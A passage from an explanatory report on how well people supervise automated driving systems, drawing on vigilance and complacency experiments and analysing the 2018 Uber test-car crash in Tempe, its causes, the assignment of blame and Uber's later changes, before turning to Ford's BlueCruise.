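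Mole and colleagues tested unprompted takeovers directly, also in a simulator. In each 15-second trial, the car followed a recorded path into a bend. At some point the software added a constant error to the car's rate of turn, making it drift towards the edge of the road. Participants had to keep the car on the road, and took control by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel. The errors ranged from negligible to large enough to need rapid action.

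The researchers judged each response by the time that remained before the car would have left the road:

time left at takeover = time left at failure − reaction time

If a car would leave the road 4.7 seconds after a failure and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, she has 3.2 seconds to steer back. In an experiment by Mole and colleagues, drivers reacted more slowly and less consistently to gentler steering failures. Counting spoken target letters, which took no visual attention, also affected their responses. The researchers used these results to simulate plausible failures on real roads and predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes. But the participants had to watch for only 15 seconds at a time and knew that the steering would fail, so they were about as ready as a supervisor can be.

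Drivers who react quickly to a system's error may still not correct it in time. Mole and colleagues note that drivers in earlier laboratory work responded to obvious, critical steering failures within 1 to 2 seconds, but could take considerably longer to steady the car. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people supervised a Level 2 system in a simulator until it reached its limit in a bend. They reacted in 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, including time spent getting their hands to the wheel, but all 32 crossed into the oncoming lane.

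The same 32 people also faced false emergency braking, and 25 of them failed to override it with the accelerator, even though half of the 32 had received an explanation like the one in a car's manual. This supports leaving the problem of false braking to designers.

### Watching for rare events

Takeover studies usually begin shortly before the failure, whereas a real supervisor may have watched for hours. During the Second World War, radar operators had been missing signals late in their watches. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how hours of watching affect detection in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). For two hours, people watched a pointer on a blank dial move one step every second. About a dozen times in each half-hour it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key when they saw this happen.

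Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and more slowly after that. Many later experiments with other tasks found the same pattern, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The decline is typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15, and it can start sooner when the task is demanding.

A self-driving car gives its supervisor far fewer signals than Mackworth's dial. At an average of 30 mph, a car that makes one serious error every 10,000 miles makes one every 333 hours. Mackworth's subjects would have seen about 8,000 double jumps in that time. But a road is more interesting than a blank dial, and other traffic gives the supervisor reasons to keep looking. The clock test therefore shows that detection declines, but not how much it declines in a car. It also doesn't fully explain why attention fails, since Mackworth's subjects still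 caught most of the jumps in the second hour.

Experiments with simulated partial automation suggest that monitoring a machine is hard mental work, and that drivers get worse at it because they are overloaded rather than bored. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because an extra task might keep a bored supervisor alert but would make an overloaded one perform worse.

### Bainbridge's ironies

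*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) draws on Mackworth's work and mainly discusses industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, begins with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. The designer may have given little thought to helping anyone do these tasks.

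According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source of information effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She concluded that an automatic alarm must do the monitoring, but asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

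She also objected that human monitoring requires operators to check decisions they cannot follow. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better and faster than the operator, using more information, and then asks the operator to check them. The operator cannot follow each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Similarly, someone supervising a car cannot check how the software has classified every object on the street, and has to judge the software by whether the car's movements look right.

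Taking over is difficult for other reasons. Physical skills decay without practice, especially the fine timing of control movements, so an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may overcorrect like a beginner. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act without that background, when the process is probably behaving strangely. Bainbridge therefore thought that the job, which she described as "very boring but very responsible", called for more skill than ordinary manual control.

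Her remedies depend on how fast a failure develops. If the operator has several minutes, they can work out what is happening and shut the process down by hand. If there are only seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If no such response was possible and a failure would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. Many driving errors leave only seconds, so by her standard a person is a poor backup for a car that fails to detect a van at 100 km/h.

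She also wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". An automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, and lane-centring might similarly hide a wheel-alignment fault by steering against it. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training.

Some of Bainbridge's argument applies less to cars than to industrial plants. Supervisors can see the road through the windscreen, which gives them much of the knowledge that her operators had to build up in the control room. Most supervisors also drive by hand at other times. Stopping a car is often simple and fairly safe, unlike shutting down an aircraft's engines in flight. Mackworth's subjects went on catching many signals after half an hour, so the half-hour limit is too strong if it means that monitoring becomes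 useless after that. But Bainbridge's argument about failures that develop within seconds does not depend on that limit, because even a fresh and attentive person may lack the time to respond.

### Complacency

Automation complacency can affect someone who is wide awake. It depends on what the person has come to believe about the machine, whereas the vigilance decrement depends on how long they have been watching. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) tested complacency in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*.

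In two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They had to catch any fault the automation missed. For some participants, the automation caught a constant share of faults, either about 88% or 56%. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

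People with the constant systems caught about a third of the faults that the automation missed, while people with the variable systems caught about four-fifths. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When other participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly everything with either kind of system. The people with other work to do probably gave less attention to an automated task that had behaved consistently. Tiredness alone cannot explain the results, because all the groups worked for the same time.

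Those participants saw far more failures than a supervisor does, because a driving system that missed 12% of hazards would never leave the test track. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman made the test more realistic by having the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. When participants had other tasks, fewer caught a failure that came in the last ten minutes than one that came in the first ten. Both experiments used flight tasks on a computer screen, so the percentages don't transfer to cars, but the results make it plausible that a supervisor who also has a phone, or a tablet for test notes, will neglect a machine that has been working well.

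Telling people to be suspicious may not help much. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a case study of medical software whose users made automation-induced errors even when they stayed vigilant, followed the instructions and said they did not trust it.

### Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 Volvo employees as drivers on a Swedish test track. An automated car followed another car at about 70 km/h for half an hour with almost no errors. Then the car in front swerved, revealing either an inflatable imitation of a stopped car or a full garbage bag about three seconds ahead.

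In the first experiment, 30 people received brief instructions to supervise what the researchers called a self-driving car. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself this time, and only one person had begun steering before it did.

The second experiment used 16 people and removed the automatic braking. They read a two-page manual that emphasised their responsibility, and the car reminded them to look at the road if their eyes wandered. After 15 minutes, the car drifted into the neighbouring lane, and six people did nothing. After 30 minutes, five of the 16 drove into the garbage bag, though all five had been looking ahead for the last five seconds before they hit it. None of the five had their hands on the wheel, whereas all 11 people who avoided the bag had taken hold of the wheel.

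The third experiment tested the obvious remedy by giving 60 people a half-hour class, in most cases days before the drive. The class covered the car's inability to detect objects in the road and included a video on what to do about one. Half the participants also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of those 30 hit the obstacle, compared with seven of the 30 who received no reminders. Seven of the nine had their hands on the wheel.

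In the two experiments without automatic braking, 21 of 76 people (28%) crashed. With so few participants, the uncertainty range is roughly 19% to 39%. Many of those who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realised too late that it wouldn't. Those who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 among those who avoided the obstacle. Participants gave these ratings afterwards, so crashing may have influenced their answers.

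Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers' main problem was understanding that they needed to act, but their figures show that looking still mattered. In the third experiment, 38% of the people who crashed glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. Some of the crashes therefore involved ordinary lapses of attention, while in others, more surprisingly, people watched the obstacle all the way.

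The participants knew they were in an experiment, had a backup safety driver in the car, and were approaching objects that could not hurt them. A few gave these reasons for not acting. But the experiment lasted only half an hour, and people who supervise the same car for months have longer to develop the trust that was associated with crashing. The 28% should not be applied to public roads, but the experiment does show that a serious problem remains even after reminders and a short class.

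### Combining the machine's errors with the person's

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat a test car and its safety driver as one system. They argue that a company should be able to show three things before it tests on public roads: that the supervisor is alert enough to respond in time, that she handles failures adequately, and that the machine fails in ways a person can realistically supervise. In its simplest form, the combined failure rate is

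unhandled errors per mile = machine errors per mile × probability that the person misses one

An error counts as missed here if the person notices it but responds too late or in the wrong way. A missed error doesn't always cause a crash. For example, the car may drift into an empty lane.

Koopman and Osyk argue that people become more likely to miss an error as errors become rarer, so better software may not always make testing safer, as it would if the probability of a miss stayed fixed. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

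| Machine errors | Share that the person misses | Unhandled errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 1,000,000 miles |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 50 | 1 per 500,000 miles |
| 1 per 1,000,000 miles | 1 in 2 | 1 per 2,000,000 miles |

Between the first row and the second, the software's error rate falls tenfold, but the test car becomes twice as dangerous because the person misses a larger share of the errors. If the person had missed 1 in 100, the car would have been as dangerous as before. The combined system gets worse whenever the person's miss rate grows by a larger factor than the software's error rate shrinks.

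This cannot continue forever, because at worst a person misses every error. In the last row, the person is barely useful, but the combination is still safer than before because the machine hardly ever fails. Koopman and Osyk call the bad stretch in the middle the "valley of degraded supervision". A company that relaxed its supervision as the software matured would do so just when the supervisors needed more support. But the curves are hypothetical, and the two do not claim to know how deep the valley is or whether every test programme passes through one.

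Everyday driving suggests that people miss a larger share of a machine's errors when those errors are rarer. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, a commentator's article, observes that drivers using ordinary cruise control stay alert because they have to adjust it every few miles. The experiments on complacency point the same way, but none measured the miss rate in a car at several different error rates, which the curve requires.

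The simple formula also leaves out the harm that supervisors do when they intervene. A person may grab the wheel when the machine was about to do the right thing, and swerve into another car. Adding this gives

dangerous events per mile = (machine errors per mile × probability of a miss) + (needless interventions per mile × probability that one creates a danger)

Suppose that a supervisor intervenes needlessly once every 500 miles and that one in 5,000 of these interventions creates a danger. This adds 0.4 dangerous events per million miles, raising the total in the table's second row from 2 to 2.4. A supervisor who intervenes sooner will miss fewer errors but create more danger through needless interventions, so telling her always to take over at the first doubt also carries risk.

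The miss rate can also rise for a reason unrelated to attention. Bloomfield and colleagues note that safety drivers report the errors they find easiest to detect, engineers fix those, and the harder ones remain. Suppose 90% of errors are obvious and the supervisor misses 1 in 10,000 of those, while the other 10% are subtle and she misses 1 in 100 of those. Overall, she misses about 1 in 900 errors. Once the engineers have fixed all the obvious errors, she misses 1 in 100, although she is as attentive as before. If the machine originally made one error per 1,000 miles, it now makes one per 10,000, but the errors she misses fall only from 1.09 to 1.00 per million miles.

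In that example, the car is no more dangerous than before, because fixing some errors cannot raise the combined rate if the others stay as frequent and as hard to catch as they were. The rate rises only if supervisors get worse at catching the remaining errors or if the new software introduces errors of its own. Anyone estimating the curve would need to separate these effects, because they call for different remedies.

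The data would have to include both corrected and uncorrected errors. A missed error on an empty road leaves no crash report, so engineers would have to find it by replaying the sensor logs. For each intervention, they would need to simulate what the car would have done otherwise, to tell a necessary takeover from a needless one. They would also need to record the kind of error, the time available, how long the supervisor had been on shift and how long since she last had to intervene.

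Even with perfect records, such data accumulate slowly. Showing with 95% confidence that supervisors miss fewer than 1 in 100 errors requires about 300 errors with no misses, by the same statistical rule as for false braking. At one error per 10,000 miles, a company would have to drive 3 million miles, and it would probably change the software many times along the way.

### Whether trained supervisors do better

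A testing company can argue that its safety drivers differ from the people in these experiments. It can select them, train them for weeks, limit their shifts, put a second person in the car and use a camera that raises an alert when they look away. Safety drivers can also lose their jobs, a risk that volunteers in a simulator don't face.

The experiments support parts of this reply. Practice helps. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers responded a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their performance, though that schedule is much stricter than a limit on shift length. In the Volvo experiments, reminders largely stopped drivers' long glances away from the road.

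The claim that training makes people act when a reliable machine fails has the weakest support. Half an hour in a classroom did not achieve that, but this was only a little training, and the people who received it did not supervise cars for a living. Victor and colleagues deliberately excluded test drivers from their experiments, and neither the clock test nor the flight simulations used professional safety drivers, so we can't tell from these results how well such drivers perform. If professional training cut the 28% crash rate tenfold, safety drivers would still miss nearly 3% of sudden failures of that kind, which is more than the 1 in 50 in the table. But those failures left drivers only about three seconds after the obstacle came fully into view, and many errors leave more time.

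A direct test would expose working safety drivers to rare, unannounced failures late in an ordinary shift and compare their responses with those of untrained drivers in the same car. Deliberately causing failures in public traffic would endanger other people, and drivers on a closed track may guess that a failure is coming. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to make a computer fail more often just to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. That objection applies less to safety drivers, whose job is to distrust the software.

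## The 2018 Uber test-car crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own automated driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90. Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, so the only backup was the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. She had completed Uber's training and knew the route, but she was looking down until about a second before the impact.

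### From first detection to impact

The crash happened at 9:58 on a Sunday night, on a dry road with street lighting. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop. Herzberg was crossing from the median, on the car's left, at a point with no crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The first classification in the table came from radar and the rest from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

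| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
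| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software recognises an emergency and holds off braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez turns the wheel |

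Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the emergency for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

When the radar first detected the pedestrian, the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. Gentle braking, at less than 0.2 g, would have been enough to avoid hitting her. The software did not brake because it never predicted that she would walk into the car's lane.

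The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from how objects of its class usually move. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, which left it with a single position that couldn't show she was moving. Judging by the lane widths, she walked about 9 metres across the road in those 5.6 seconds.

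The car's automated driving system could recognise pedestrians, but it did not by default allow for one crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

Uber's training prepared operators for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and Vasquez and others told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. Uber was therefore relying on its operators to handle a common hazard as well as rare, unforeseeable errors.

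### Why the car did not brake hard

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for a way around it. Uber called this "action suppression" and introduced it because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently.

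The worry was reasonable, because a car that brakes needlessly is more likely to be rear-ended. In the previous 18 months, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

Like Uber's software, ordinary automatic emergency braking waits before braking to avoid false alarms. After this delay, Uber's software braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Uber did not allow it to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe, whereas ordinary systems brake after the delay.

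The formula for the last moment to brake, *T* = *v*/(2*a*), shows what this meant at 1.2 seconds. Rearranged, it gives the deceleration needed to stop in time:

*a* = *v*/(2*T*) = 19.2/(2 × 1.2) ≈ 8.0 m/s², or about 0.82 g

This calculation is idealised and is not an NTSB finding. It treats 43 mph (19.2 m/s) as constant and assumes that the brakes reach full force at once. Allowing for the car's slight slowing raises the figure to about 0.85 g. Either way, the car needed to brake harder than the software's limit of 0.71 g, but less hard than the 0.92 g that Tempe police found it could manage on that road. It was just about physically possible for the car to stop, but only if full braking had begun within roughly a tenth of a second.

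One second later, with 0.2 seconds left, stopping in time would have taken more than 4 g, which no road car can achieve.

Braking at 0.71 g from the moment the software recognised the emergency would not have prevented the collision, but on the same assumptions it would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20 mph. Even that reduction was not possible under the 5 m/s³ limit on how fast braking could build up, because the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time remaining. With both limits, the software would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop in time. Removing the one-second wait would therefore have helped only a little unless Uber also changed the limits.

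The NTSB concluded that the car gave no alert when that second began, although IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, published before the final report, said that it did. The second was meant to give the operator time to act, but she had no way of knowing it had begun. The dashboard tablet showed the route and the car's movement, so even an attentive operator could not have learned from it that the software had detected an emergency.

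Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. The car delayed braking for a second so that the operator could take over, but an attentive operator might have spent that second waiting to see whether the car would brake.

### What Volvo's own system might have done

Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking worked normally when a person was driving but were switched off when Uber's system took over. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB this was because their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread signals, and because the car's brake module had no rule for which one to follow if both systems sent braking commands.

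Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded. Because nobody knew exactly how Herzberg had moved, it ran 20 variants with different walking speeds and crossing angles. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. Even when the driver did not respond, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 variants, because slowing gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

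Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the system's upper limit for responding to pedestrians. One result is hard to reconcile with the rest of the NTSB's account. The NTSB reported that the system could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, so a car travelling at 43 mph would still be doing about 15 mph.

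Independent tests support the general result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same car model and speed, and a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In tests by Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, another Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided an adult dummy crossing its path at speeds up to 37 mph.

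Volvo's system would have begun braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The larger difference is that Volvo's system would have braked at once, even if braking could not prevent the crash.

The warning might also have helped. Vasquez would have had to brake fully within about 1.4 seconds of it to stop short of Herzberg, which is little time for someone looking at a screen. But braking slightly later would still have slowed the car, and the warning would have come well before she looked up on her own.

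### What the operator was doing

Vasquez, then 44, had worked for Uber since June 2017. Uber's three-week training included classroom sessions and practice on a closed course with motorised dummy pedestrians. Trainees had to pass a written test and a driving test before going out with a mentor. Vasquez had since completed the Tempe route 73 times with the software driving. She had no reprimands, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The award criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, and did not include watching the road.

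Video shows that before the drive began, the operator took a phone from a backpack and placed it at the bottom of the centre console. Streaming-service records show a television programme playing on her account from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip.

The car was moving for 31.5 of the 39 minutes it spent on public roads, and Vasquez spent 34% of that time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car crashed on its next lap. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The final glance began about six seconds before impact, around the time the radar detected Herzberg, and lasted about five seconds.

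Vasquez, however, told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data show no input from her during the last 19 minutes. The human-factors expert Marc Green reports in *Death By Uber 4* that she has said she was using the messaging app Slack for work. The evidence that she was watching the programme is circumstantial because the camera did not capture the phone's screen, but the streaming record and the direction of her glances agree well.

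Complacency after 73 runs of the same route fits Vasquez's inattention better than the vigilance decrement, which does not explain much of it. She had been driving or supervising for only about 45 minutes, and she was already looking towards the console before the car reached a public road.

The operator could still respond to an alert. Just over 19 minutes before the crash, the software disengaged with an audible warning, and she took control three seconds later. When the software failed to respond to Herzberg, it gave the operator no usable warning.

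### Whether an attentive operator could have stopped

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin responding. It measured the lower figure from when the car left a long bend, 3.9 seconds before impact, because drivers in a bend tend not to look beyond their lane, and the higher figure from the first radar detection.

Both estimates have full braking starting no later than about two seconds before impact, roughly the time the car would have needed to stop from 44 mph. That seems cautious, since braking at 0.92 g could have started as late as about 1.1 seconds before impact (*v*/(2*a*)) and still stopped the car in time. An operator who first looked for hazards at the end of the bend would then have had about 2.8 seconds, somewhat more than the NTSB's lower estimate.

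Green doubts that this was enough. He argues that many ordinary drivers would have hit Herzberg, because she wore dark clothes, came from the side and was where they would not expect a pedestrian. Supervising a reliable machine slows people's reactions further. He concludes that Vasquez's looking away "had no effect on the outcome".

The visibility evidence does not fully resolve his doubts. Four days after the crash, at the same hour, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet away. But the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that someone would be there. The test shows that Herzberg was visible, but not how soon an unsuspecting driver would have noticed her. Video from the car makes the road look much darker than investigators found it.

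Green's conclusion is still too strong. An operator who got the brakes fully on only 0.7 seconds before impact would have hit Herzberg at about 25 mph instead of 39 mph, and slowing the car might have given her time to get further across. The NTSB claimed only that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, which seems right.

### How Uber supervised its operators

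Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One sat behind the wheel, and the other sat beside them with a laptop and recorded unusual events. Uber then made the driver responsible for recording too, on the grounds that a new tablet had made it simple enough for one person. The change also let Uber run more cars. Vasquez began her training as the second person and switched to working alone that October.

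The NTSB accepted that the tablet had made recording easier but found that the remaining operator had more to do and had to look away from the road to use it. There was also no longer a second observer who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road. The operator streamed a television programme for 39 minutes, and probably would not have done so beside a colleague who was recording what the car did.

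A camera in the car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash.

Those 18 cases came from infrequent checks, so the true number of violations was probably higher. They show that Uber sometimes enforced its rule and had good reason to know operators were breaking it.

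Uber's self-driving division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also managed safety. The division had no formal safety plan either. IEEE Spectrum reports that Uber instead encouraged staff to follow company values such as "Sometimes we fail, but failure makes us smarter."

The state did little to make up for this. Arizona's committee to oversee self-driving vehicles met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum. An executive order from 1 March 2018 required companies testing cars with nobody inside to confirm in writing that they met certain conditions. Uber did not have to submit anything, because its cars had an operator. In effect, Arizona treated a person in the driver's seat as enough of a safeguard, without asking how the company would keep that person attentive.

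### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The table compares its practices.

| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| People in the car | One | Two, with the driver responsible only for watching the road and taking over |
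| Time in the driver's seat | Up to 10 hours, with a break after at most 4.5 | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
| Checks on attention | Video that supervisors rarely reviewed | A camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds, and notifies a supervisor |
| Volvo's warning and emergency braking | Off while the software was driving | On |
| Software's response to an emergency | No braking for one second, and no hard braking merely to soften a crash | Braking without the wait, even if only to soften a crash |
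| Limit on how fast braking builds up | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Object's earlier positions when its classification changes | Discarded | Kept |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | No assumed destination | May be crossing the road |

Uber also created a separate safety department, expanded its training and had each operator sign the phone policy. To keep Volvo's system on, it moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands. The technical problems that had led Uber to disable that system were real, but the companies solved them within nine months.

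When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, braked and avoided her. This is a weak test of the software's general ability, since Uber's engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this crash. Uber also reported that ending the one-second wait had not increased false hard braking. But it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a single short loop, so the result is weak evidence about faster roads.

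The lower speed may have mattered as much as any of the software changes. A car at 25 mph has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph, and its supervisor has more time to react to anything a given distance away. Uber made so many changes at once that no one could tell from its later record which of them worked.

The NTSB judged that the second operator and the new camera system only began to address Uber's poor oversight. It recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system, a company-wide process for identifying risks and checking that precautions work. Uber expected to need four to five years to finish.

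The other five recommendations went to public bodies. The NTSB asked NHTSA to make companies submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments, including how each company monitors its operators. Submission was voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had submitted one, although 62 held testing permits in California alone. The NTSB asked Arizona to require an application that includes a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review each application before granting a permit. It also asked the national association of state motor-vehicle agencies to urge other states to do the same.

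### Who was to blame

The NTSB said the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and inadequate measures against their complacency, as well as Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. The NTSB thought the methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood might explain that decision.

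Unlike prosecutors, the NTSB does not assign fault or legal liability under its own regulations. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. According to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, the charge of negligent homicide came in September 2020, long after Uber had settled with Herzberg's family. On 28 July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). The plea was to an "undesignated" felony, which a court can reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completes her probation.

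The car's intended design was Level 4, and Uber's procedures required Vasquez to watch the road whatever the level. The Arizona State Law Journal describes the car as Level 3, which would give her a strong defence because a Level 3 user may look away. The journal also questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but Vasquez had to respond almost instantly only because she looked up so late.

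Green objects to how the NTSB ranked the causes. He argues that investigators tend to single out the person who acted last before a crash, even when others had more time and knowledge to prevent it. Uber had months to design a safer test programme, while Vasquez had seconds to react. He adds that the NTSB did not apply its apparent rule consistently, since Herzberg's crossing and the software's errors also came just before the impact.

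Green is right that the NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention the software's failure. However, the NTSB does mention it in its formal findings, where it criticises Uber for not managing the software's limitations, for preventing hard braking when a crash was unavoidable and for switching off Volvo's system. Green's complaint therefore applies mostly to the statement of probable cause, although that is the part most people read.

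He also calls "automation complacency" circular, because investigators infer the state of mind from the crash and then use it to explain the crash. That criticism would be fair if the crash were the only evidence, but video recorded what Vasquez was doing throughout the trip, and experiments had already shown that people neglect reliable machines.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the moral and legal blame when the system fails, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

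Much of the Tempe case fits that description. Uber chose the software's limits, switched off the other safeguard and removed the second operator. Vasquez had no say in any of these decisions, but she was the one who ended up with a criminal conviction. The fit is imperfect because she did have one important form of control, since she could have overridden the software at any time by pressing the brake pedal.

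The case for holding her responsible is also stronger than it would be for someone who had daydreamed. Uber had told operators not to use phones, and its policy was to dismiss anyone who did so while operating a car. She placed the phone in the console before setting off. Watching the road was her main job, and other people on the road had not agreed to take part in a test. In a statement accompanying the NTSB's report, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, stressed that she knew about the ban, though he blamed complacency at Uber as well as hers. Complacency helps explain why breaking the rule felt safe to her, but it doesn't make a 26-second look at a console involuntary.

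Vasquez's responsibility does not reduce Uber's, but the remedies differ. Replacing her would have put another operator alone in the same car, with the same lack of checks, in a workforce where at least 18 people had already broken the phone rule. If Uber had kept Volvo's system on, the car would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her much more slowly, even with Vasquez looking at her phone. The company's decisions matter more than the operator's for preventing another crash, although the NTSB's statement of probable cause lists the operator's first.

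## Consumer cars that ask their owners to supervise

An owner who switches on a Level 2 system takes on most of the job that Uber paid Rafaela Vasquez to do. The owner does it on the way home from work, in a car they may have bought to make the drive less tiring, and has no employer to train them or check on them.

### What the owner switches on

Ford's BlueCruise is a useful example because investigators examined it in detail after two fatal crashes in 2024. The NTSB's final report on both crashes, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), describes how the system worked in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E.

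BlueCruise combines lane-centring with adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed chosen by the driver and slows for a slower car ahead. It starts only if the car is centred between visible lane markings and the driver is looking at the road and holding the wheel. On certain mapped highways, which Ford calls Blue Zones, she may let go of the wheel at speeds up to 80 mph. On other roads she must keep her hands on it. The system runs on most roads with suitable markings, at up to 113 mph.

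The car can switch between these modes several times in one trip. When it leaves hands-free mode, it displays a dashboard message to take the wheel. One of the two drivers who later crashed received two such messages in about ten minutes of recorded driving and took the wheel within two seconds each time. These handbacks work because the software can detect the limit it has reached, such as the end of a mapped road, but the driver gets no message when the software fails without detecting it.

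Other limits are harder for an owner to discover. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle. Ford defines a stationary vehicle as one that the sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed the system this way to avoid braking for signs and overpasses. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system, but it does not mention the 65 mph limit.

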